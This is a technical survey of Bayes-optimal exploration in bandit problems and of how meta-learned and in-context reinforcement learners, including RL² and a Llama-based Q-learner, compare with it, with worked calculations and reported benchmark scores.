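# Meta-learned and in-context reinforcement learners as approximations of Bayes-optimal exploration

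## What Bayes-optimal exploration is and how learners are compared with it

Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from its outcome. A learner that always takes the option that currently looks best may never find a better one, but one that keeps experimenting gives up reward. Bayesian decision theory determines how much a learner should experiment, given a stated probability for each possible situation. The learner should try an uncertain option when what it may learn is worth more than the reward it gives up. Bayes-optimal exploration is behaviour that meets this standard exactly.

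Bayes-optimal exploration has been a standard since the 1950s. Researchers now train neural networks with memory on large collections of tasks, and the networks develop ways of learning new tasks that nobody programmed into them. Some of these networks learn from reward alone, which is called meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. Others learn to imitate a learning algorithm, and large language models can adapt to a task from the history in their prompt while their weights stay fixed. Interpreting measurements of how close any of them comes to Bayes-optimal exploration requires exact definitions of that ideal and of the simpler rules that researchers use alongside it.

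### Bandits, beliefs and regret

The bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is the simplest problem in which a learner must choose between gaining information and collecting reward. The learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the first statement of the problem to a 1933 article by W. R. Thompson, a Yale biostatistician concerned with medical treatments. The problem remained unsolved for decades.

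A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the tasks it might face. In the version that Jacko studies, there are two arms, each gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. As rewards come in, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior into a belief, its probability distribution over tasks given what it has seen so far. With this prior, the belief about an arm depends only on how many successes and failures that arm has produced. After s successes and f failures, the probability that the next pull succeeds is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 1/2 for an untried arm, 2/3 after a single success, and 1/3 after a single failure.

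The usual score for a learner is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Regret depends on the task, and it can be reported for a single fixed task or averaged over the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward when the task comes from the stated prior and the learner can use its whole history, so it also has the lowest average regret. That regret is generally still above zero. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that the expected reward of a learner that already knows the task is an upper bound for any Bayesian learner, and that the two are equal only in degenerate cases, such as a prior that admits only the true task. With two arms and uniform priors, a learner that knew the better arm would average 2/3 of a success per pull, or 2,000 successes over 3,000 pulls. By Jacko's calculation,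 the Bayes-optimal learner averages only about 5 fewer.

Exploration is Bayes-optimal only relative to a prior over tasks. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set up the same objective for trained networks in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, and note that it assumes the true task is among those the learner considers possible. If the prior changes, or the learner is given tasks from outside it, the best way to explore changes too.

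### The belief as part of the state

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit, an action changes the learner's situation as well as producing a reward. The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. It usually also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A learner that knows all of these can plan its best course of action in advance, but one that doesn't know the transition probabilities has no definite model to plan with.

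The way around this is to count the belief as part of the state. The enlarged problem is the Bayes-adaptive decision problem, or Bayes-adaptive MDP, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives its Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) }

Here s is the ordinary state, b the belief, a an action and R its immediate reward. The sum runs over possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability averaged over the tasks the learner still considers possible, and b′ is the belief after using Bayes' rule to update on the move from s to s′. The learner may not know which task it faces, but it knows how its belief would change after each possible outcome, so it can plan ahead without knowing the task. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) points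 out that a policy that plans this way accounts for the learner's uncertainty at every future step as well as its current uncertainty.

In a bandit the belief is the only state there is, and the equation becomes simple enough to show where the value of information enters. Write m(b, a) for the expected reward of arm a under belief b, and V(b, n) for the most a learner can expect from n remaining pulls without discounting. Then

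V(b, n) = max over a of { m(b, a) + E[V(b′, n − 1)] }

where E averages over what the arm might pay. Subtracting V(b, n − 1), which is the same whichever arm the learner pulls, does not change the choice. So the Bayes-optimal learner picks the arm with the largest sum of two terms:

m(b, a) + { E[V(b′, n − 1)] − V(b, n − 1) }

The term in braces is the value of information, which is how much more later reward the learner can expect if it chooses after an observation rather than without it. It is never negative, because the learner can always ignore what it saw. It is zero for an arm whose payoff the learner already knows, and for every arm on the last pull.

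The equation does not reward novelty for its own sake. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only when doing so raises expected future returns. Suppose a learner knows that one arm yields 0.5 and that another has a success rate somewhere between 0 and 0.4. No observation of the second arm could change a later choice, so exploring it has no value despite the uncertainty.

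### A safe arm and an unknown arm

For example, a learner might choose between a safe arm that always gives a reward of p and an unknown arm that gives 0 or 1. With a uniform prior on the unknown arm's success rate, its expected reward is 0.5. When one pull is left, only the expected reward matters, so the unknown arm is worth trying if p is below 0.5.

Now give the learner two pulls, and let p lie between 1/2 and 2/3. If it starts with the safe arm it learns nothing, takes the safe arm again, and ends with 2p. If it starts with the unknown arm, it earns 1/2 on average from that pull. Half the time the arm pays 1, the expected reward rises to 2/3, and the learner stays with it. The other half the arm pays 0, the expected reward falls to 1/3, and the learner switches to the safe arm. The total is

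1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × p) = 5/6 + p/2

which exceeds 2p as long as p is below 5/9, or 0.556. The same sum splits into a cost and a benefit. Starting with the unknown arm costs p − 1/2 at once, and the value of information is 1/3 − p/2. At p = 0.52 the learner gives up 0.02 to gain about 0.073. At p = 5/9 each side comes to 1/18 and the learner is indifferent.

With three pulls, the threshold is 13/22, or 0.591. After a first failure, the learner takes the safe arm twice, for 2p. After a first success, it pulls the unknown arm again, expecting 2/3. If that pull also succeeds, it stays, expecting 3/4, and otherwise it switches to the safe arm for p. The expected total for these last two pulls is 7/6 + p/3. Averaging the two cases and adding the first pull's 1/2 gives 13/12 + 7p/6, which exceeds the 3p from always taking the safe arm when p is below 13/22. A fourth pull raises the threshold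 to 0.616. The learner should give up more immediate reward to explore when more pulls remain, because it has more chances to use what it learns.

A simpler, approximate calculation assumes that the learner tries the arm once and then commits to a choice for good. For three pulls, this gives a threshold of 7/12 (0.583), which is slightly too low because it ignores the option of abandoning the arm after a success followed by a failure. Researchers use a rule of this kind, called the knowledge gradient. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe a related search problem in which looking only one step ahead makes the agent inspect the options in the wrong order, which yields 11.3 in expectation, compared with 11.4 for the best order. They add that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large in other instances of the problem.

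### The Gittins index

Doing this arithmetic for long runs means working backwards from the last pull through every combination of counts. For two arms with 0-or-1 rewards, Jacko solved runs of up to 4,440 pulls on a computer with 32 GB of memory, although textbooks often describe exact solution as hopeless. The longest run took days to solve. Exact solution gets harder with more arms, because each one multiplies the number of combinations.

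In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones solved one important class of problems, bandits with independent arms, an endless run and discounted rewards. Each arm gets a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends on that arm alone, and the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest index. The index is the sure payment per step at which a Bayes-optimal learner is indifferent between that payment and the uncertain arm. It is the threshold value of p in the safe-arm example, with a discount factor in place of a fixed number of pulls. Scully and Terenin define the index as a lump sum instead. A payment of λ on every step is worth λ/(1 − γ) as a lump sum, so the two definitions differ only in units. They prove that a policy is optimal in this class of problems if and only if it always picks an arm with the highest index.

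Exact index values require a computer, but a short calculation gives a lower bound for the unknown arm. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and consider a learner that pulls the unknown arm until its first failure and then takes a sure reward of λ on every later step. Under the uniform prior, the first t pulls all succeed with probability 1/(t + 1), so the expected discounted number of pulls is the sum of 0.9^t/(t + 1) over t ≥ 0, about 2.56. The expected discounted reward from those pulls is the sum of 0.9^t/(t + 2), about 1.73. This plan beats taking λ from the start whenever λ is below 1.73/2.56, or about 0.677. A better stopping rule could only raise this figure, so the arm's index is at least 0.677, which exceeds its expected reward of 0.5 because pulling the arm also gives the learner a chance to learn.

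The optimality result also does not hold in general when the arms are correlated, so that pulling one gives information about another. It fails too when the run has a fixed end, as is usual in experiments with trained systems. The Gittins policy then only approximates the Bayes-optimal one, and Jacko notes that this approximation tends to explore too little when a discount factor is used in place of the fixed end.

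### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Because the exact policy is expensive, most comparisons involve simpler rules.

A greedy policy always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward. One version tries each arm once and then compares the observed averages. Another compares the expected rewards under the learner's belief, m(b, a), which is the Bayes-optimal rule without the value of information. R. N. Bradt, S. M. Johnson and Samuel Karlin proved in 1956 that this second version is optimal when the learner knows that the two success rates add up to 1 but not which arm has which. A success on one arm then carries the same information as a failure on the other, so both arms are equally informative and differ only in immediate reward. Greedy choices by a trained system therefore do not prove that it lacks an incentive to explore, because greedy choices are optimal under some priors.

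In other problems, the greedy policy can stop learning altogether. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a seller who knows that one of two demand curves applies. In one example, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so a sale or a refusal does not change the seller's belief. Harrison et al. prove that a greedy seller, who maximizes expected profit on each sale, can settle at such an uninformative price. They also prove that two modest changes to the policy prevent this and keep the total loss bounded however long the selling goes on.

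UCB, short for Upper Confidence Bound, adds a bonus to arms tried less often and picks the highest sum. In the common form that Jacko examines, the score of an arm after n pulls of that arm and t pulls in all is

average reward so far + √(α ln(t + 1)/n)

with α a constant that the user sets. The bonus shrinks as the learner pulls the arm. While the learner neglects it the logarithm keeps growing, so every arm eventually gets another turn. The formula contains neither the prior nor the number of pulls that remain.

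Thompson sampling, which comes from the 1933 article, draws one possible task from the belief and acts as if it were the true one. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) describes this as an approximation to the full Bayes-adaptive policy. The probability that the algorithm pulls an arm equals the probability, under the belief, that the arm is best. Unlike UCB, it uses the prior, but like UCB, it ignores how many pulls remain. It also doesn't take into account what could be learned from a pull.

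The rules choose differently in the safe-arm problem. In this example, the safe arm gives a reward of 0.55, and the learner makes its first choice in a run of either three pulls or one. UCB's bonus for an untried arm is treated as infinite.

| Rule | First choice, three pulls | Only choice, one pull |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | unknown arm | safe arm |
| Greedy (by expected reward) | safe arm | safe arm |
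| UCB | unknown arm | unknown arm |
| Thompson sampling | unknown arm with probability 0.45 | unknown arm with probability 0.45 |

Only the Bayes-optimal rule changes with the length of the run. Thompson sampling here tries the unknown arm too rarely when there is time to benefit from the result and too often when there isn't.

Jacko calculated exactly how much these departures increased regret over longer runs, using backward recursion rather than simulation, for four pairs of success rates (from 0.1 and 0.3 up to 0.7 and 0.9) and up to 2,400 pulls. The greedy policies did badly on all four pairs because they stuck to one arm too soon, and relatively often it was the worse one. UCB had five to ten times the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy when α was 2, as in the original design, or 1, which some researchers have used because lower values tend to do better in practice. It still had about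 twice the regret when α was 0.18, which is far below the values with theoretical guarantees (those above 1). The study leaves out Thompson sampling and other randomized rules.

When the success rates were 0.1 and 0.3, the knowledge-gradient rule beat the Bayes-optimal policy. The Bayes-optimal policy does best on average over the prior, but a rule that suits a particular task can beat it there and do worse on others. A trained system can therefore score above or below the Bayes-optimal policy on a few hand-picked tasks without being better or worse than it on average.

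### Why the yardsticks disagree

UCB and the Bayes-optimal policy come from research traditions with different aims. Jacko describes one, which goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, as putting complete learning first. Over an endless run the learner must identify the better arm with certainty, and its earnings along the way come second. To achieve this it must pull every arm infinitely often. T. L. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under certain conditions, regret on a fixed task must then grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pulls, and UCB came out of that theory. Researchers today judge Thompson sampling largely by the same standard. In the Bayesian traditions, how much reward the learner should give up in order to learn depends on the discount factor or the number of remaining pulls, so an optimal learner can stop exploring before it knows for certain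 which arm is better.

A Bayes-optimal learner may settle permanently on an inferior arm, which economists call incomplete learning. According to Harrison and colleagues, Rothschild (1974) found in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* that a seller who discounts future profit and experiments optimally with a finite set of prices is not generally certain to learn the demand for the product. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, used a simpler proof to extend this result to discounted bandits with many arms. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a broader class of problems. They found that the learner's belief converges under general conditions, though not always to the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in some cases.

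The safe-arm problem shows why. Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 per pull and the discount factor is 0.9. The unknown arm has an index of at least 0.677, so the learner tries it first. If the first two pulls fail, the arm's expected reward falls to 0.25, and a third pull would give up 0.25 in expected reward compared with the safe arm. At best, that pull would reveal the arm's true success rate. Under the current belief, knowing the rate would add an average of about 0.0156 per step, because the rate is probably below 0.5, in which case the learner would take the safe arm anyway. The discounted total over all later steps is nine times that, or about 0.14. This is less than 0.25, so the learner takes the safe arm. Pulling the safe arm gives no information about the unknown one, so the belief doesn't change and the learner never switches back. If the unknown arm's true success rate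 is 0.8, the first two pulls both fail with probability 4%, so at least 4% of runs end this way under a policy that no other can beat on average.

Discounting causes the incomplete learning in that example. Jacko corrects the common belief that the Gittins policy always leads to incomplete learning, citing Frank Kelly's 1981 proof that the version for undiscounted rewards identifies the better arm. A short run has the same effect as a low discount factor. With three pulls and a safe arm at 0.55, the Bayes-optimal learner tries the unknown arm and abandons it after one failure. This leaves it on the inferior arm in about 10% of tasks, averaged over the prior.

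Researchers use suffix failures to diagnose poor exploration in language models. A suffix failure is a run in which the learner never again chooses the best arm after a given round. The abandoned arms above are suffix failures, yet the policy that produced them is optimal, so a suffix failure alone does not prove a departure from Bayes-optimality. The relevant comparison is between the learner's rate of suffix failures and the Bayes-optimal policy's rate for the same prior, discount factor and number of rounds.

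That comparison can be severe in long undiscounted runs. For two arms with uniform priors, for example, the average regret over 3,000 pulls is about 5 successes. A learner that spends the last 1,500 pulls on an arm whose success probability is at least 0.1 lower loses at least 150 successes, so the average can stay near 5 only if this happens in no more than about one run in thirty.

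## Why reward training across many tasks favours Bayes-optimal exploration

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the training objective of a network that learns by reward on many tasks, even though nobody programs a prior, Bayes' rule or backward planning into the network. Ortega and colleagues showed that this follows from how training generates its data.

### From average reward to Bayes' rule

Training repeats one cycle. It draws a task θ from the training distribution with probability P(θ), resets the network's memory to a fixed starting state, and lets the network act for T steps. It then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Over many cycles this pushes up the average return:

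J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | θ, π]

The policy π chooses each action from the history h, which contains the actions and outcomes so far. It never sees θ.

Now take all the training runs that share a given history. The probability that training draws task θ and the run then produces history h is

P(θ, h) = P(θ) × Π π(a_k | h_k) × Π P(o_k | θ, h_k, a_k)

where a_k is the action at step k, o_k its outcome (including the reward), and h_k the history before it. The policy's factors are the same for every task, because the policy sees only the history. They therefore cancel when we ask how likely each task is given the history:

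P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(o_k | θ, h_k, a_k)

This is Bayes' rule with the training distribution as the prior. Among the runs that reach a history, the tasks occur on average in the proportions that a Bayesian learner would assign to them, and the next reward from action a averages m(b, a), the expected reward under the belief b. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[m(b₁, a₁) + m(b₂, a₂) + … + m(b_T, a_T)]

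which is the total that the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* confirms that the two objectives are identical when every episode counts towards the score.

In the two-pull problem with a safe arm, training can favour Bayes-optimal exploration without a belief calculation. Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.52 per pull, and training draws 12,000 tasks in which the unknown arm's success rate is uniform between 0 and 1. If the network tries the unknown arm first in every task, about 6,000 first pulls succeed. A second pull of the same arm would succeed in about 4,000 of those tasks, but in only about 2,000 of the 6,000 where the first pull failed. These frequencies match the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 given by Bayes' rule. A policy that tries the unknown arm first, repeats it after a success and switches to the safe arm after a failure averages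 1.093 per task, against 1.04 for always taking the safe arm. Training that compares average returns therefore favours the exploring policy without an exploration bonus.

The advantage depends on training by reward. Ortega and colleagues also describe a network that learns to imitate an expert who knows the task. This expert would pick the unknown arm in the 48% of tasks where that arm's success rate exceeds 0.52. A learner that can't see the task imitates the expert best by picking that arm on the first pull with probability 0.48, which is Thompson sampling. The training data have the same Bayesian frequencies in both cases, but the imitation target doesn't reward the information gained from the first pull.

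The best exploration policy also depends on which rewards count towards the score. The methods in *VariBAD* (2019) and *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) train a network across tasks and score it on the reward it earns while it is still learning each task. Some other methods leave the first few episodes out of the score. Reward lost to exploration in those episodes then doesn't lower the score, so the best policy gathers more information than it would if they counted.

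### The optimum and what training finds

The reasoning above identifies the best policy for the objective, but it doesn't show that gradient training will find that policy. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training will do so.

The network needs enough memory to tell apart histories that call for different actions. In a bandit with 0-or-1 rewards, counts of successes and failures are enough. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 20 units to predict coin tosses, and its memory states formed a grid much like a table of heads and tails counts. Other tasks lack this regularity, and in the worst case the number of histories the memory must distinguish grows exponentially with their length.

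Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how training can get stuck even when the network has enough memory. An untrained network doesn't reliably use what it finds, so at first exploring lowers its reward with little later gain. Training then teaches it to avoid exploring, which leaves it without the information it needs to learn to exploit.

The safe-arm problem shows roughly how large this trap is. If the network makes its second choice at random regardless of the first outcome, starting with the unknown arm earns 1.01 on average and starting with the safe arm earns 1.03. If it instead makes the right second choice with probability q and otherwise chooses at random, exploring earns more only when q exceeds about 0.27. This is because the network gains only a fraction q of the value of information (0.073), and that gain must exceed the 0.02 it gives up by starting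 with the unknown arm. Early training can push the network away from the optimum before q reaches this threshold.

Norman and Clune tested RL², a recurrent network trained on total reward, on bandits in which one arm always gave a reward that was above average but not the best. RL² scored 56.1, while Thompson sampling scored 123.3 and their own method, which trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting, scored 127.7. They report that longer training did not help.

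The objective needs no exploration bonus, but a bonus may still help training reach the optimum. Researchers distinguish exploration within a task from meta-exploration, the varied behaviour that training needs to discover good ways of exploring. Ortega and colleagues' recipe for reward training provides this variety by starting with random actions and gradually making the choices more deterministic. HyperX, the method in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, instead adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero, so that training ends on the original objective.

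A network that doesn't explore may still be behaving optimally. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a choice between a sure reward of 0 and an uncertain arm whose average reward varied between tasks around −1. They calculated that never trying the uncertain arm was best when that average varied little, when individual rewards were very noisy, or when the run was short. (The calculation fixes the number of exploratory pulls in advance, so it only approximates the exact optimum.) Recurrent networks trained by reward followed the same pattern. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting point, under conditions where exploring was better but close to the boundary. Some learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm. All had the same objective, so one trained network's behaviour is weak evidence about what its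 objective favours.

Training must also give later rewards enough weight when crediting earlier actions. Suppose the known arm succeeds with probability p = 0.52 and training multiplies the second pull's reward by γ. Trying the unknown arm first is worthwhile only if the discounted expected gain on the second pull, 0.073γ, exceeds the expected loss on the first, 0.02, so γ must be above about 0.27. With γ = 0, the Bayes-optimal policy for the objective is greedy. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) varied a discount of this kind, applied from one attempt at a task to the next. The best value depended on the environment, and the puzzle game MineSweeper benefited from a relatively high one, such as 0.9.

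The policy is optimal only for tasks drawn from the training distribution, and designers often have only a finite sample of those tasks. A policy can be optimal for the sampled tasks and still do worse on new ones, so *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) measures regret under the distribution that produced the sample. Run length is also part of the distribution, and Lange and Sprekeler found that networks trained for one run length did worse at others.

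The distribution of training tasks can arise without anyone choosing it. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with limited memory, trained on a single long stream of data, must keep returning to some memory state, and that each return starts a new segment that acts like a separate task. They regard this as an open problem for AI safety because designers can't easily control what such a network learns to do.

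### Removing the conditions one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether exploration emerges without an exploration bonus and what makes it disappear. They started from the pretrained language model Llama 3.2 3B and trained a small set of added weights so that the model estimated the value of each action from a text record of past actions, observations and rewards. They used Q-learning, which moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. At test time the model took the action with the highest estimate.

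One environment was a bandit with three arms and 0-or-1 rewards, where each episode was a single pull. The other was based on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t. In both environments, each task continued across episodes and ended after each one with probability 1/n, so it lasted n episodes on average.

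Rentschler and Roberts then varied the number of tokens (units of text) that the model could see, the discount factor between episodes, and n. The scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and an oracle that knows the task scores 1. Unless the first column gives a different value, n is 30, the context is 1,024 tokens and the discount factor between episodes is 0.9.

| Setting | Three-arm bandit | Frozen Lake |
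|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256-token context | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128-token context | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64-token context | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32-token context | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit across episodes | little change, no score given | 0.408 |

With the full set-up, the agent scored above Thompson sampling's 0.614 on the bandit task. This fits the theory, since Thompson sampling ignores how many pulls remain, but the study has no Bayes-optimal baseline, so we can't tell how close the agent came to optimal. Training also gave later pulls less weight than the score did. A discount of 0.9 and a 29-in-30 chance that the task continues gave the next pull a weight of 0.87 in training, whereas the score counts every pull in full. Even an agent that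 optimized the training objective perfectly would therefore explore somewhat too little to maximize the score.

With one episode per task, every pull comes from a new bandit with interchangeable arms, so nothing the learner sees can help it later and every policy has an expected score of 0. The network's score of 0.043, with a 95% margin of 0.130, is consistent with that. The ablation confirms that exploration can't raise the score without recurring tasks, but this is true by construction. The score of −0.050 in Frozen Lake is more informative, because a learner there can beat random movement even in a single episode, for instance by not walking into walls. Rentschler and Roberts name running into walls as the most significant kind of failure in their gridworld, so training seems to have fallen short of the optimum here.

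Memory had a clearer effect. Bandit performance collapsed between 64 and 32 tokens, while in Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, most of the score was already lost at 256. More memory didn't always help in the bandit task, where 256 tokens did better than 1,024. A longer context can hold more evidence, but the network also has to learn to use it during training.

### Why exploration survived without credit across episodes

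Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to vanish when they set the discount factor between episodes to zero. In the bandit, each pull was then credited only with its own reward, so training did not reinforce pulls for the information they provided, yet performance hardly changed.

They explain this as "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A standard value network estimates an arm's average reward. If its estimates instead varied like draws from the range of rewards that the history leaves plausible, then choosing the arm with the highest estimate would amount to Thompson sampling. The network would try uncertain arms because their estimates vary more, without any training signal for doing so. They cite Hataya and Imaizumi's *Transformers as Stochastic Optimizers* (2024) for the source of the variation, a theoretical paper showing that transformers can generate random and pseudo-random numbers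 from their input. They also ran repeated trials on the same bandit with different random histories in the context. The choices varied widely between trials at first and became more uniform as evidence accumulated.

A greedy policy could produce the same pattern. With uniform success rates, all three arms start out equally attractive, so the first choice depends on small estimation errors that differ between contexts. The policy then stays with that arm if the pull succeeds and moves to an untried arm if it fails. Early choices would vary between trials and later ones would settle down, even without the network drawing any samples.

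In this bandit, greedy choices are also hard to distinguish from optimal ones by score. For tasks of exactly three pulls, the greedy policy is Bayes-optimal and would score about 0.28. If a task can instead end after any pull with probability 1/3, a greedy policy that breaks ties in favour of untried arms would score about 0.34. The network trained with credit across episodes scored 0.325, with a margin of 0.082. This score is compatible with near-optimal behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network learned the value of information.

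Adding a safe arm with a reward of 0.55 would distinguish the explanations, because a greedy learner would never try an unknown arm, while a Thompson sampler often would. Norman and Clune's bandits have this structure, since they include a fixed above-average arm. Rentschler and Roberts did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that no established theory supports their account. The greedy explanation seems simpler, because Q-learning trains a network to estimate average rewards.

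Frozen Lake gives better evidence that the credit horizon matters. The score was 0.670 (margin 0.074) with credit across episodes and 0.408 (margin 0.089) without it. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that pseudo-Thompson sampling becomes less accurate when the value of an action depends on a longer future. Part of the 0.408 probably arises more simply, because the agent receives its reward in the same episode in which it searches for the goal. Credit within the episode is therefore enough to encourage a search, and memory lets the agent reuse the route later. Credit across episodes adds a reason to accept a slow episode now to find a shorter route for later ones.

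The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports that the agent closed 55.2% of the distance between random and oracle performance, apparently in the same configuration that scored 0.670. Using 0.552 in place of 0.670 would reduce the gain from 0.262 to 0.144.

*MAGE* (2026), a method for training language agents over repeated attempts at a task, provides similar evidence. Agents trained with each attempt credited only for its own result had lower average success than agents trained on the improvement from one attempt to the next. But when training passed credit between attempts using each attempt's total reward, the agents did well in one environment and barely improved in another, a simulated shopping site. Training can therefore fail to produce exploration even when a long credit horizon rewards it.

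### Random actions in training and testing

Rentschler and Roberts trained their network on data from uniformly random actions, collected before training began. Q-learning can in principle learn the best policy from such data, because its target assumes the best next action whatever the recorded agent did next. The random data therefore don't add a hidden exploration bonus to the objective, but they do remove the problem of meta-exploration. A network that learns from its own choices can stop trying uncertain arms and so never find out what they were worth, as Norman and Clune describe. Here the data continued to include every arm, whatever the network had come to prefer. The experiment tests whether a purely reward-based objective favours exploration when the data already contain it, but doesn't establish whether a network that gathers its own data would learn to explore.

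Random data also differ from the histories that a good policy produces. Once a learner has found the best of three arms, it may pull that arm ten times in a row, but a random agent chooses the same arm in any given ten consecutive pulls with probability 1/3⁹, or about one in 20,000. The network must therefore extrapolate to judge actions after a long run of exploitation, when a Bayes-optimal learner must decide whether further exploration is worthwhile.

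The test contexts raise a related difficulty because Rentschler and Roberts filled them with episodes of random actions before each test. The network therefore never started from an empty history or from one that its own choices had produced. If any of those episodes came from the task under test, the network got information about it without having to explore. The wide variation in its first choices suggests that the episodes contained little information about the current arms, though this is unclear from the paper's description. Even uninformative episodes could matter, because they keep the input close to the training data and may cause the variation that looks like sampling.

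A stricter test would train a network on its own choices, start it with an empty context, include a safe arm and compare its behaviour with the exact optimum. It would also need a control network without pretraining, since Llama may already have had some ability to learn from a history. The existing results support the view that useful exploration depends on recurring tasks and memory, and the Frozen Lake comparison supports a long credit horizon as a further condition. These results are much weaker evidence that reward training alone leads a network to the Bayes-optimal policy.

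## Recurrent networks trained by reward

In November 2016, two research groups applied this kind of training to recurrent networks, which carry an internal state (their memory) from one step to the next. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, mostly chose tasks without special structure, such as bandits with independent arms, where they could compare their network with well-studied algorithms. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, were more interested in tasks with regularities that a network could learn to use.

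### How RL² works

The name refers to one reinforcement learner inside another. A slow, standard algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. The network itself is the fast learner, and it adapts to each new task only by changing its memory.

At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Past actions and rewards are its evidence about the task, which is unknown. A network trained on a single task could rely on the state alone, because its weights would already encode what to do. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their own network, its performance on bandits fell to chance. In RL², a layer of 256 recurrent units combines the new input with the memory, and an output layer converts the result into a probability for each action.

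Duan and colleagues call a series of episodes on the same task a trial. The network keeps its memory between episodes within a trial, because what it found in the first episode, such as the location of a target, still holds in the second. When a new trial begins, the task changes and the memory returns to its starting state, which in Bayesian terms returns the learner to its prior. Duan and colleagues also tried resetting part of the memory after each episode but saw no improvement.

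The outer algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), runs the network on a large batch of trials and then updates the weights. A second recurrent network, the baseline, predicts how much reward is still to come. TRPO makes an action more likely if it did better than the baseline predicted and less likely if it did worse, and it limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. TRPO optimizes the discounted total reward for the whole trial, so an action in the first episode can get credit for reward in a later one.

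In the bandit experiments, most of this credit depends on the baseline, because Duan and colleagues used a setting that relies on actual rewards for only the next step or two and on the baseline's predictions after that. Training can then reinforce an exploratory pull only if the baseline has learned to predict more reward when the history contains more information about the arms.

### Bandit scores

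Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms and runs of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Rewards were 0 or 1, and each arm's success rate came from a uniform distribution. They gave the Gittins index and Thompson sampling the true prior, and tuned the size of UCB's bonus separately for each setting. The greedy policy here pulls the arm with the highest expected reward under the belief. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

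| Pulls | Arms | Gittins index | UCB | Thompson sampling | Greedy | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 380.6 | 401.6 |
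| 500 | 10 | 437.8 | 437.1 | 429.5 | 395.0 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

The runs of 10 pulls are a weak test of exploration, because the greedy policy does almost as well as any other. In the runs of 100 pulls, RL² beats the greedy policy by about 4 to 7 successes and roughly matches the Gittins index. RL² scores slightly higher than the index with 5 and 10 arms, but this doesn't mean it beat the Bayes-optimal policy, because the index isn't exactly optimal for runs of fixed length and Duan and colleagues computed it only approximately.

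RL² falls behind the Gittins index at 500 pulls. With 5 arms the gap is about 4 successes, which could be chance, because each average has a standard error of more than 2. With 50 arms the gap is 25. The best of 50 arms has an average success rate of 50/51, so always choosing it would yield about 490 successes. The Gittins index gets about 26 fewer than that and RL² about 51 fewer, so RL² has nearly twice the regret.

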